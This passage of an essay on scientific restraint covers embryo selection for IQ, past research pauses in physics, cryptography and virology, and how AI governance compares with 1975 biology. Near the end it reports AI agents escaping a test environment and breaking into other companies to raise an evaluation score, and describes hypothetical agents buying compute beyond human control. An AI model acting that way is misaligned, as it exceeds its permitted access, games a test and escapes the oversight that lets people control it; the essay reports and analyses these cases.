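Even that estimate was too high, because the formula assumes that a difference in score predicts as much between siblings as between strangers. Parents who carry variants associated with doing well in school also tend to provide a home that helps their children do well. A score built from unrelated people picks up both influences. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so the part of the score that reflects the home doesn't help in choosing between them. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* reports that about half of the prediction for cognitive and educational outcomes came from such differences between families. The gain falls from 3.6 points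 to 2.6 if that means half of the predicted variance, or to 1.8 if it means that a given difference in score predicts only half as large a difference in IQ between siblings as between strangers.

Scores have improved since then. In September 2026 Nucleus published a model that uses about seven million variants, which it tested on roughly 40,000 siblings of European ancestry. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that it explained about 19% of the variation in the comparison within families. Since the test used siblings, the figure needs no further discount for home advantages. With $R^2$ at 0.19, the formula gives

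$$15 \times 1.54 \times \sqrt{0.095} \approx 7.1 \text{ points}$$

Nucleus's own estimate is 7.2 points. The company also gives a figure of 14.3 points, which is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. For parents whose embryo would otherwise be chosen at random, the relevant gain is the gap between the best embryo and the average, which is half as large.

| $R^2$ | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 20 embryos | 100 embryos |
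|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (about 2018) | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| 0.19 (Nucleus, 2026) | 5.4 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 11.6 |
| 0.33 (common variants, perfectly measured) | 7.1 | 9.4 | 11.4 | 15.3 |

The table assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a baby, which often does not happen. If the best of ten fails and the parents use the second best, the expected gain at an $R^2$ of 0.19 drops to 4.6 points. Many couples would also have fewer than ten embryos to choose from. Herasight hopes that scientists will learn to make eggs or sperm from ordinary body cells, which would provide far more embryos. But going from ten to a hundred would add only four or five points at the present accuracy.

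Many parents could be disappointed even if there were a gain on average. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, a typical figure, then at an $R^2$ of 0.19 the sibling with the higher score would have the higher IQ about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores usually predict less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people in the original data.

Independent assessments are less favourable than the companies' figures. *Want a tall, smart child?*, from the University of Melbourne, judges polygenic scores by the standards used for any medical screening test. It finds the predictions extremely uncertain and describes the modelled benefits as vanishingly small, perhaps a few IQ points and one to three centimetres of height. A gain of seven IQ points would be larger, but that figure comes from the seller's own model. The review *Foretelling the Future* notes that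 most of the data on screening come from modelling, and no child born this way is old enough to have an adult IQ measured.

In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. It found that the company had not shown it could identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal, and in December CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* still listed intelligence among the traits the company predicts. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had said a year earlier that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use and that choosing embryos for intelligence or height was outside the scope of reproductive medicine, but it cannot stop a company that disagrees.

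### Delay, profit and the memory of eugenics

The wait for results seems to reduce what parents will pay for, without putting them off altogether. In *Embryo selection and economic discounting* (2026), a blogger who writes as Metacelsus explains how he and his wife are choosing among their embryos. He gives heart disease less weight than the standard health score does, because a boy born in 2027 probably won't have heart trouble before middle age, and treatment will be very different by 2072. He is still paying for the test, and the company gets its money before the child is born. A government that wanted a cleverer workforce would have to wait at least twenty years for the first workers, so delay better explains why no state has tried.

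The role of profit is harder to assess because the business has changed. In his Verfassungsblog essay on abandoned technologies, Maas lists features that seem to have made restraint easier, including a long path to an uncertain payoff, no profitable uses along the way, and public aversion. Heritable enhancement had all three until about 2020. A company could have spent decades on embryo editing with nothing to sell. Investors can now back embryo selection, which companies can sell in the meantime, and Nucleus has raised about $32 million, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Nucleus Genomics*. Preventive raised a similar amount for editing itself, which it cannot lawfully sell in the United States. A lack of investors may therefore explain some of the earlier restraint, but it doesn't explain why these companies still haven't produced any edited babies.

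Eugenics was a movement to improve populations by controlling who had children. In the twentieth century, more than half of American states passed laws under which doctors sterilised over 60,000 people whom officials considered unfit. Doctors in Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000, and the regime went on to murder disabled people. This history is one reason many people regard any attempt to breed better humans as disreputable.

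The accusation of eugenics is still common. *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’* (Ball, 2026) applies it to embryo selection, and the behavioural geneticist Eric Turkheimer calls Nucleus and Orchid "new eugenics companies". Kian Sadeghi, who founded Nucleus, replies that the company gives parents information and that they decide how to use it. The absence of state coercion is an important difference, but critics answer that pressure need not come from the state. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) argues that these firms push parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) warns that parents may come to treat children as objects and stigmatise those with unwanted traits. Ishii thinks governments should consider prohibiting the practice, perhaps with a later exception for serious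 diseases.

The accusation has not kept the product off the market. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics* (2026) describes advertisements that Nucleus put up in the New York subway, which read "IQ is 50% genetic" and "These babies have great genes". A company that feared public disgust would be unlikely to advertise there. It is unclear how many parents have chosen an embryo for intelligence, so disgust may still be keeping demand low. Disgust probably also worked indirectly, by making legislators willing to ban heritable editing and unwilling to repeal the bans, which would make disgust and the bans parts of the same explanation.

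### Danger or the law?

Two strong explanations remain for why single-gene editing has been limited since 2012. Editing could injure the child, and the rules forbade it. It is difficult to tell how much each mattered, because the danger was one of the main arguments for the rules.

Some evidence suggests that the danger of embryo editing, and not only the law, has deterred doctors. In the 2020 survey, 18 countries had no policy on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, yet no doctor is known to have travelled to one of them to do it. John Zhang's mitochondrial replacement in Mexico shows that doctors will travel to avoid American rules if they are willing to try a procedure on a patient. If the law had been the only obstacle to embryo editing, we would expect someone to have made a similar trip. The argument isn't conclusive, because some of the 18 countries may have had no suitable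 clinic, and after 2018 a scientist who went abroad would still have risked his career at home.

Other evidence suggests that the law has held back human enhancement. Denis Rebrikov wanted to implant edited embryos but said he would wait for the Russian government's permission. The companies founded in 2025 have lobbied Congress and looked at places with looser rules, which they would have little reason to do if the rules made no difference to them. But they also say they need years of safety research first, so even they cannot say what would happen if the bans were lifted now.

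Embryo selection is a cleaner test of what a law can do. Nucleus limits its services in Britain and India, where selecting embryos for traits such as intelligence is illegal. The company, the scores and the risks are the same as in the United States, and the main difference is the law. This is good evidence that a prohibition can stop a firm from openly selling an enhancement that it is able and eager to sell. It may not stop determined couples, since they can travel.

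### How much of the restraint was refusal?

The bans did almost nothing to prevent edited children before 2012, or children edited to be cleverer or taller at any time, because nobody could have produced them. They are part of the reason single-gene editing has been rare since then, especially after 2018, when the penalties became obvious. But most scientists with the necessary skill also thought the procedure too dangerous to use, and few parents needed it. Russell's counterexample therefore amounts to about a decade in which a few willing people mostly held off from a procedure that offered modest benefits and might have harmed their first patients.

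That is some evidence that rules can hold back research that a few people want to pursue. It is weak evidence that people can refuse a technology with large and immediate rewards, because heritable enhancement has never offered them. When a weak form of enhancement became feasible in the United States, where it was legal, companies were selling it within a few years, even though the expected gain was at most seven IQ points. The bans on editing will face a harder test if scientists learn to make dozens of safe changes in one embryo. If the bans still hold then, human enhancement will be a much stronger precedent than it is now.

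## What happened when other fields were restricted?

Few people had much to gain by breaking the bans on editing embryos during the years when those bans mattered. Other restrictions have been harder to obey. Colleagues or governments asked physicists in 1939, cryptographers in 1977 and virologists in 2012 to hold back work already under way.

### Fission results in 1939 and 1940

In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction could follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would build one first. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that physicists might keep results about those neutrons out of the journals, though he did not ask anyone to stop experimenting.

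Joliot-Curie's group reported in March that fission does release neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working in separate teams at Columbia University, had found the same thing and asked the Physical Review to hold their papers. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along. The physicist Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris to propose that everybody delay publication. British physicists seemed willing, but Joliot-Curie's group refused, partly because some American results had already reached the press. The Columbia papers were published, and on 22 April the Paris group estimated that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, in Hamburg, told the German army that the new physics might yield an explosive far more powerful than any in use.

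Secrecy worked much better once Europe was at war. In the summer of 1940 American journals began sending papers on fission to a committee organised by the physicist Gregory Breit. If the committee saw a military danger, it asked the author to delay publication. Journals recorded the date they received each paper, so authors who waited could still prove they had been first. The team that showed plutonium could undergo fission submitted its paper in May 1941, and the Physical Review printed it in 1946. American physicists seem to have complied almost completely. France had fallen and Britain had its own secret programme, so few physicists outside the arrangement were still free to publish.

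Secrecy about graphite may have mattered most. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In 1940 the Columbia group found that very pure graphite would work, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish. When Walther Bothe tested graphite in Germany in early 1941, his sample absorbed too many neutrons, probably because it was impure, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's result set Germany back, because some German scientists suspected the impurity and the army may have thought purer graphite too expensive.

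The silence achieved less in other respects. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker worked out for himself in July 1940 that a reactor could make a new element suitable for bombs. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing anything about fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a weapon.

### Cryptography papers and the National Security Agency

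Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had a near-monopoly on serious cryptography in the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT designed a practical encryption system based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break.

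In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the IEEE, the engineers' professional society, warning that publishing work on cryptography or presenting it to foreigners might violate arms export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two students' work himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. The MIT group had promised a copy of its paper to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. It stopped mailing copies while lawyers reviewed the matter, then resumed.

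In 1978 the government used a patent law to impose secrecy orders on two inventors, George Davida of the University of Wisconsin and Carl Nicolai of Seattle. Both complained publicly, and officials lifted the orders within months.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement with the universities. In February 1981 a study group set up by the American Council on Education recommended that authors send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but the authors could refuse. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented. Some researchers sent in papers and others never did. Academic cryptography grew quickly during this time. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper on encryption software by Ralph Merkle of Xerox, and the company decided not to publish it. Somebody passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

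The NSA's review of cryptography papers failed mainly because the researchers did not share the agency's view of the danger. Szilard's colleagues feared a German bomb, but cryptographers thought that banks and private citizens needed good codes, so they saw publication as a public benefit. Publishing could also advance their careers.

Secrets did last when very few people knew them. By 1974 IBM's cipher designers had discovered a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and they kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics didn't publish the method until around 1990. Mathematicians working for British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography several years before Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group did, and Britain concealed this until 1997. Britain's secrecy made no difference to the outside world, because the Americans found the same ideas independently. The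 US government had more success restricting products than papers, because a company that wants to sell abroad can't easily ignore a licence requirement. It restricted exports of strong encryption until about 2000.

### Three pauses on making pathogens more dangerous

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 seldom infects people, but about half of those known to have caught it have died. Biologists call such work gain-of-function research. It may help them recognise dangerous strains in nature but could also create one that escapes.

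In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day halt to such experiments. They extended it to a year to allow time for debate. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reported that the researchers ended the halt in January 2013 and the US government issued new rules a month later. No one is known to have broken the halt. As in Berg's 1974 halt, the leaders of a small field gave up a narrow class of experiments for a short time.

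The US government imposed the next pause in October 2014, when it stopped funding new studies expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air among mammals. SARS and MERS are severe diseases caused by coronaviruses. According to Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments*, officials also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever was paying for it. Kawaoka told NPR, in *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014), that he would start no new projects and would consult the NIH about those in progress. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten. According to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017), the pause ended in December 2017, when the government replaced it with an extra review of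 risky proposals.

Scientists mostly obeyed, but it was not always clear what the pause covered. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of this research, describes a case from 2016. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit with an NIH grant, reported that its Chinese partners had built hybrids of SARS-like bat viruses. It proposed to run infection experiments with them and to make more hybrids based on MERS. NIH managers flagged the plan, and a committee of the agency's scientists decided that the pause did not apply. The NIH required EcoHealth to stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth denied. The known hybrids were too distantly related to the virus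 that causes Covid-19 to have been its source. Still, the case shows how much a restriction can depend on a committee's interpretation of its terms and on researchers reporting their own results.

The current pause began on 5 May 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. The previous administration had spent years preparing a policy that was due to take effect the next day. Universities had already drawn up plans to comply with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The NIH stopped accepting applications for such work within two days and began suspending existing projects in June.

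By July it had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. Antibiotics can usually cure the disease, and it spreads too slowly to be a likely cause of a sudden pandemic. Many of the suspended studies looked for the genes that let the bacterium resist drugs, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium. The group cites a Washington Post report that the NIH's deputy director added to the list nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers had judged safe. In a letter published by ASM (2025), the American microbiologists' society, forty organisations complained that the suspensions were making the country more vulnerable to infectious disease.

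The replacement policy, United States Government (2026), came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bars federal funding for any work with a biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". These outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, altering which hosts it can infect, and bringing back an extinct agent. An independent board must review any project that might meet this definition before an agency can fund it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The policy does not prohibit privately funded experiments, though institutions that take federal money must report them. It also allows most work done purely on a computer, including the design of new agents.

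SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls. He thinks the policy could be applied in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies issue detailed guidance, which CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* expected in mid-November. Officials have also restricted work outside the laboratory. In October the NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

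All three pauses stopped some research, but nobody knows whether they prevented an outbreak. The government's two were effective in the United States because it controlled federal grants, which let it enforce a bad definition of the restricted research as easily as a good one. The 2014 definition was narrow enough for a committee to clear the Wuhan experiments, while officials applied the 2025 definition broadly enough to stop work on curing tuberculosis.

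### The campaign against mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids to build proteins and right-handed sugars to build DNA. Chemists can make the reversed versions, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of reversed molecules. Nobody has built one, and in 2024 most experts thought it would take at least another decade.

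In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that nobody should try to make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without triggering their usual defences. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up the project. Some experts thought the warning was overstated. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported one complaint that the warning included too little about how the immune system might adapt and which existing drugs might work.

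The campaign won support quickly. At the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025, nearly 100 people signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that the risks would not be severe. A UNESCO ethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, according to ECOticias. In October the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) reports that the WHO published a warning in February 2026. The WHO supported continued work on useful mirror molecules but wanted clear limits on anything that could reproduce.

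The American policy of July 2026 classes the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies may not fund it. As of September, no country had banned it by law, and some scientists thought a ban premature, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in Science. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports near-unanimous opposition to creating mirror life, but also that preventing it was proving harder than people might expect. One difficulty is where to draw the line, because a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, would help chemists make mirror drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

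The campaign is a promising example of scientists acting before a danger exists. *The threat of mirror bacteria* (AMR.Solutions, 2025) quotes James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organises much of the effort, as saying there is "a clear path to eliminating the risks" if people act early. But hardly anyone has had to give up much so far. Adamala is an exception, and the argument changed her mind. The harder test would come if a laboratory could build a mirror cell within a year and someone there thought the warnings were exaggerated.

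### Lists of technologies that people gave up

Matthijs Maas has a working list of about 160 possible cases of technological restraint. It includes technologies that people delayed for decades or centuries and others they considered but dropped. The examples in his Verfassungsblog essay include nuclear-powered aircraft, a proposed Soviet computer network and Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton nuclear bomb.

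Maas calls them candidates because he has not established why each one stalled, and many have nothing to do with deliberate control. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years, apparently because nobody thought of it. A committee stopped the Soviet computer network. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust" although an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Their armed forces may not have thought it worth having.

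Critics particularly dispute the example of the electric car. Maas writes that electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, and that they declined because buyers saw petrol engines as more masculine and better suited to touring. Critics think it much more likely that batteries were too weak, and point out that batteries have improved enormously in recent decades. Defenders reply that more buyers would have attracted more investment, which might have improved batteries sooner. Even if the defenders are right, the case shows only that a technology's success can depend on taste. No one restricted research on electric cars, so the case provides no evidence about whether a rule against them would have worked.

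Many historians doubt that the Tokugawa shogunate imposed a general ban on firearms in Japan for 250 years, since villagers kept large numbers of guns to protect their crops.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a narrower test. It looks for "resisted technological temptations", cases where existing institutions long held back something people had a strong incentive to pursue. The main example in its paper *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* is American nuclear power. In 1973 the government expected nuclear plants to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but the actual share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. AI Impacts blames regulations that grew stricter until new plants were unprofitable. Slower growth in demand and cheap natural gas probably contributed. China has kept building reactors, although AI Impacts notes that even new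 plants there use types designed before 1970.

AI Impacts' other main examples are geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and vaccine trials in which doctors infect volunteers on purpose. Both are now less clear examples of successful restriction than they once seemed. British researchers infected volunteers with the Covid-19 virus in 2021, and in 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor geoengineering experiments. AI Impacts counts biological weapons as a mixed case because the Soviet Union ran a secret programme.

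AI Impacts also disputes the common view that research will simply move abroad. It argues that most new work in any industry comes from a few cities with the right skills, money and laws, and that such clusters are hard to rebuild elsewhere. Copying a finished technology is much easier. If so, a rule in one leading country can slow a whole field, provided it comes before the breakthrough. Fission is a partial counterexample, since refugees from Europe rebuilt much of nuclear physics in America within a few years.

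### Why the lists cannot give a success rate

Suppose that $S$ attempts at restraint succeeded and $F$ failed. The success rate is

$$\frac{S}{S+F}$$

We can't calculate a success rate from a list of successes without knowing how many attempts failed. If all 160 of Maas's candidates were real successes, the rate would be 80% with 40 failures and about 5% with 3,000. Nobody has counted the failures, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because it is unclear whether, for instance, a single critical letter to a newspaper would count as an attempt.

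Historians may also have missed some successes, for the reason Maas gives about unbuilt weapons. If they noticed only a quarter of the successes, the true number would be 640, and with 3,000 failures the success rate would rise from 5% to about 18%. Both errors could be large, and we do not know which is larger.

One good case is enough to refute the claim that restraint never happens, so the lists are still useful for that. They are less useful for learning what makes restraint work. If 80% of the successes were in small research fields, that would be little evidence that small size helps unless small fields were less common among the failures.

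### Conditions that recur

The cases in this section at least include some failures.

| Case | Who could ignore it | Cost of obeying | How clear the line was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Every laboratory | Credit for a major discovery | Clear | Collapsed within about two months |
| Fission, from 1940 | Laboratories outside the Allied countries | Delayed credit | A committee decided | Held during the war |
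| Cryptography papers | Nearly every author | Publication and academic freedom | Vague | Faded during the 1980s |
| Bird flu, 2012 | Anyone who had not signed | A year's delay | Fairly clear | Held until the signatories ended it |
| Pathogen funding, 2014 | Scientists with other funding | Loss of grants for three years | Disputed at the edges | Largely held, with exemptions |
| Pathogen funding, 2025 | Scientists with other funding | Loss of grants with no fixed end | Vague | Still in force |
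| Mirror bacteria | Nearly everyone | Little so far | Clear for a whole cell only | No known attempt |

Restraint held when few people could break it, or when one funder could punish those who did. It also helped if researchers gave up little by obeying. Breit's committee reduced the sacrifice by protecting authors' priority, and the flu researchers did so by setting a short time limit. The 1939 agreement failed because a single group could publish and take the credit. The NSA's review failed because authors had little to fear from refusing and did not believe they were doing harm.

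The clarity of a restriction seems to matter less for compliance than one might expect. The 1939 restriction failed to secure compliance even though it was clear, while scientists have obeyed the vague rules of 2025 because their grants depend on it. Vagueness does affect whether a restriction stops the right research.

Timing may also matter. Paul Berg later said that Asilomar succeeded because scientists settled the issue "before an entrenched, intransigent, and chronic opposition developed", as quoted in Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*. He doubted that the same kind of meeting would work for newer technologies, which often involve commercial interests and moral conflict. The mirror-life campaigners are following his advice by acting early, whereas the NSA acted after the main ideas were already in print.

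These patterns are plausible, but seven cases are too few to establish them. Four conditions that are each present or absent can combine in sixteen ways, so most combinations never appear in the table. The conditions also tend to occur together. War, for example, brought government money, fewer independent laboratories and a shared enemy at once, so we can't tell from the fission case which of them kept physicists quiet. The cases are also famous, and anyone who looks for explanations after learning how each ended will probably find some that fit.

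## How does AI research differ from biology in 1975?

In 1974 few people worked on recombinant DNA, one agency funded most of them, and obeying the moratorium delayed their work by only a few months. AI has many more researchers and no dominant funder, and developers would lose a great deal by obeying a restriction. But the most advanced AI work needs equipment far scarcer than anything the biologists used.

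| Feature | Biology, 1974–75 | AI, 2026 | Effect on control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | A small field whose leaders knew one another | Thousands, in several countries | Harder |
| Organisations | Many university laboratories | A handful of leading developers | Easier |
| Funding | Mostly one public agency | Mostly private investors | Harder |
| Profit | Years away | Already large | Harder |
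| Military interest | Strong but secret in the Soviet Union | Open rivalry between the United States and China | Harder |
| Feared harm | A few specific kinds of infection | Many kinds, some of them disputed | Harder |
| Containment | Sealed rooms and weakened bacteria | Software that can act over the internet | Harder |
| Copying a finished result | By growing a sample | By copying a file | Harder |
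| Equipment | Cheap and common | Scarce chips in large data centres | Easier |

### People, money and profit

AI research involves too many people for a four-day conference like Asilomar to settle matters for the whole field. Eleven people signed the 1974 letter, and 155 came to Asilomar. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a single petition, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026, and that figure includes only those willing to give their names.

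Far fewer organisations matter in AI, however. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, which summarises Stanford University's annual survey of AI, attributes more than 90% of the notable frontier models of 2025 to companies. The United States produced 50 notable models that year and China 30, according to Quartz. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, lists seven frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The head of any of them can stop a training run with an order, whereas Berg's committee had to persuade scientists one by one.

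No agency has the power over AI developers that the NIH had over biologists. Quartz reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though Chinese government funds have also put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that a few countries, companies and deals account for much of the investment. A few big investors could therefore attach safety conditions to their money, but this would slow the companies they expect to profit from.

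Biology already had commercial prospects in 1975. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, reports that a few weeks before Asilomar, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb, a historian of genetics, thinks that if the news had come out, the scientists' self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quickly. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) also describes a tension between safety fears and commercial hopes, going back to Morrow's frog experiment. But no company yet had a product to lose. By contrast, Axios estimated in the summer of 2026 that roughly 40% of the value of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI, so a long halt to AI research would hurt many people who have never worked in the field.

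### Rival governments

The Soviet Union already had a secret biological weapons programme in 1975, and Cobb says members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Agreement was easier because the Americans did not know this. If they had, some would surely have objected to any pause.

Governments today are well aware of their rivals' AI programmes. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos model had found security flaws that nobody had noticed for nearly two decades, and any government that spies on computer networks would want such a system. Sebastian Mallaby argues in CFR's *The AI Trilemma* that American policymakers are pursuing three conflicting aims: staying ahead of China, calming an anxious public and keeping innovation alive. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points, by the measure Quartz reports.

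A rule that only the United States adopted would still cover much of the field, because more AI researchers and developers live there than in any other country. Stanford HAI found that the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, so that share may shrink.

### The feared harm and how it could spread

Berg's critics had a specific fear, that bacteria carrying tumour-virus DNA would escape. Berg later wrote that his group put off the experiments until it "could be sure that the risk was nonexistent". The standard was strict but applied to only one kind of experiment.

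AI researchers worry about many harms. The LessWrong proposal cites a 2023 survey in which 86% of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI-generated disinformation, and 73% about biological weapons made with AI's help. No single precaution deals with both. When Grace compared the two fields in 2015, she thought the dangers of AI were less familiar than those of recombinant DNA, and that fewer leading practitioners took them seriously.

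Her point about practitioners is out of date. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The harm has also become more concrete. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The 1975 rules aimed to prevent this kind of laboratory escape. People still disagree about how such an incident could grow into a catastrophe.

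Sydney Brenner warned before Asilomar that accidents with altered organisms, unlike car accidents, would be "self-replicating and could also be contagious". Software that can copy itself poses the same danger. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described hypothetical agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and operate beyond human control. Biologists could reduce the danger by using bacteria weakened so that they were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The nearest equivalent in AI is a frontier model's need for expensive chips, which makes a stolen copy useless on a home computer. This protection weakens as algorithmic progress makes models cheaper to run, and an agent with money could rent the chips. Unlike bacteria, an agent could also look for weaknesses in the systems that contain it.

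Researchers also copy techniques differently now. In the 1970s, a biologist learned a new technique from a journal, asked a colleague for samples and then had to make it work in the lab. AI companies publish much less. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, developers released 80 without the training code and made only four fully open-source, according to a summary by Fudan University. Secrecy slows imitators, but it also makes breaches of research restrictions easier to hide. A biologist in 1974 had to publish to get credit, whereas an AI company can profit from a method it never discloses.

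Chips would give a regulator of AI its main advantage over the NIH in 1975. Anyone with a few enzymes and some bacteria could join DNA, while training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can design or make. The buildings that house these chips use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, so governments can monitor them. Monitoring would help much less with controlling research on algorithms, because scientists can test many ideas on a small scale.

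AI developers therefore have much stronger reasons than Berg's colleagues had to break a restriction, but there are fewer places where they could break one on the largest training runs. The 1974 moratorium, which relied on goodwill, is a poor guide to what AI companies would do voluntarily. A government could also achieve more by regulating a few of these companies than the moratorium would suggest.

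### How commentators have used the comparison

Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* regards the move of research from universities to private companies as the key difference. Noema's *The Humility Of Bioscientists* (2026) sees a difference in temperament between cautious biologists and AI's "hyper-scaling accelerationists". The history does not support that very well, since Watson soon turned against the moratorium, and many employees of AI companies were petitioning for a slowdown three months after Noema's article.

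Cobb thinks technologies are never inevitable, because they result from decisions about funding. But he thinks society has to decide before large financial interests develop, and that for AI it is already too late to do much until the harms become overwhelming. The recombinant DNA guidelines only partly support this view. Companies followed them even after they had money at stake, but by then the rules were in place and getting looser.

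Other writers focus on who makes the decision. In a February 2025 session on Asilomar and AI, Shobita Parthasarathy said that Asilomar had taught scientists to put technical experts at the centre of such controversies and leave the public out, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar’s legacy* (2025). Hurlbut's essay *Taking responsibility* argues that such self-regulation eventually breeds distrust. Luis Campos draws on the Cambridge hearing of 1976, where a protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!" In Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, he says that people weigh the promise and risks of new technologies in familiar ways even when the technologies differ. Cambridge is a useful precedent for AI because its review board could question the scientists and their critics for months while the disputed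 work was paused. Unless AI work were paused first, the models would go out of date while a similar board examined them.

Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) compares the language of the two Asilomar meetings. In 1975 the scientists made a promise about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into rules. The 2025 meeting produced 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only 10% of attendees, and those who endorsed them made no commitments. The AI petition of July 2026 resembles the entreaties because its signatories did not offer to stop working. They stated that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

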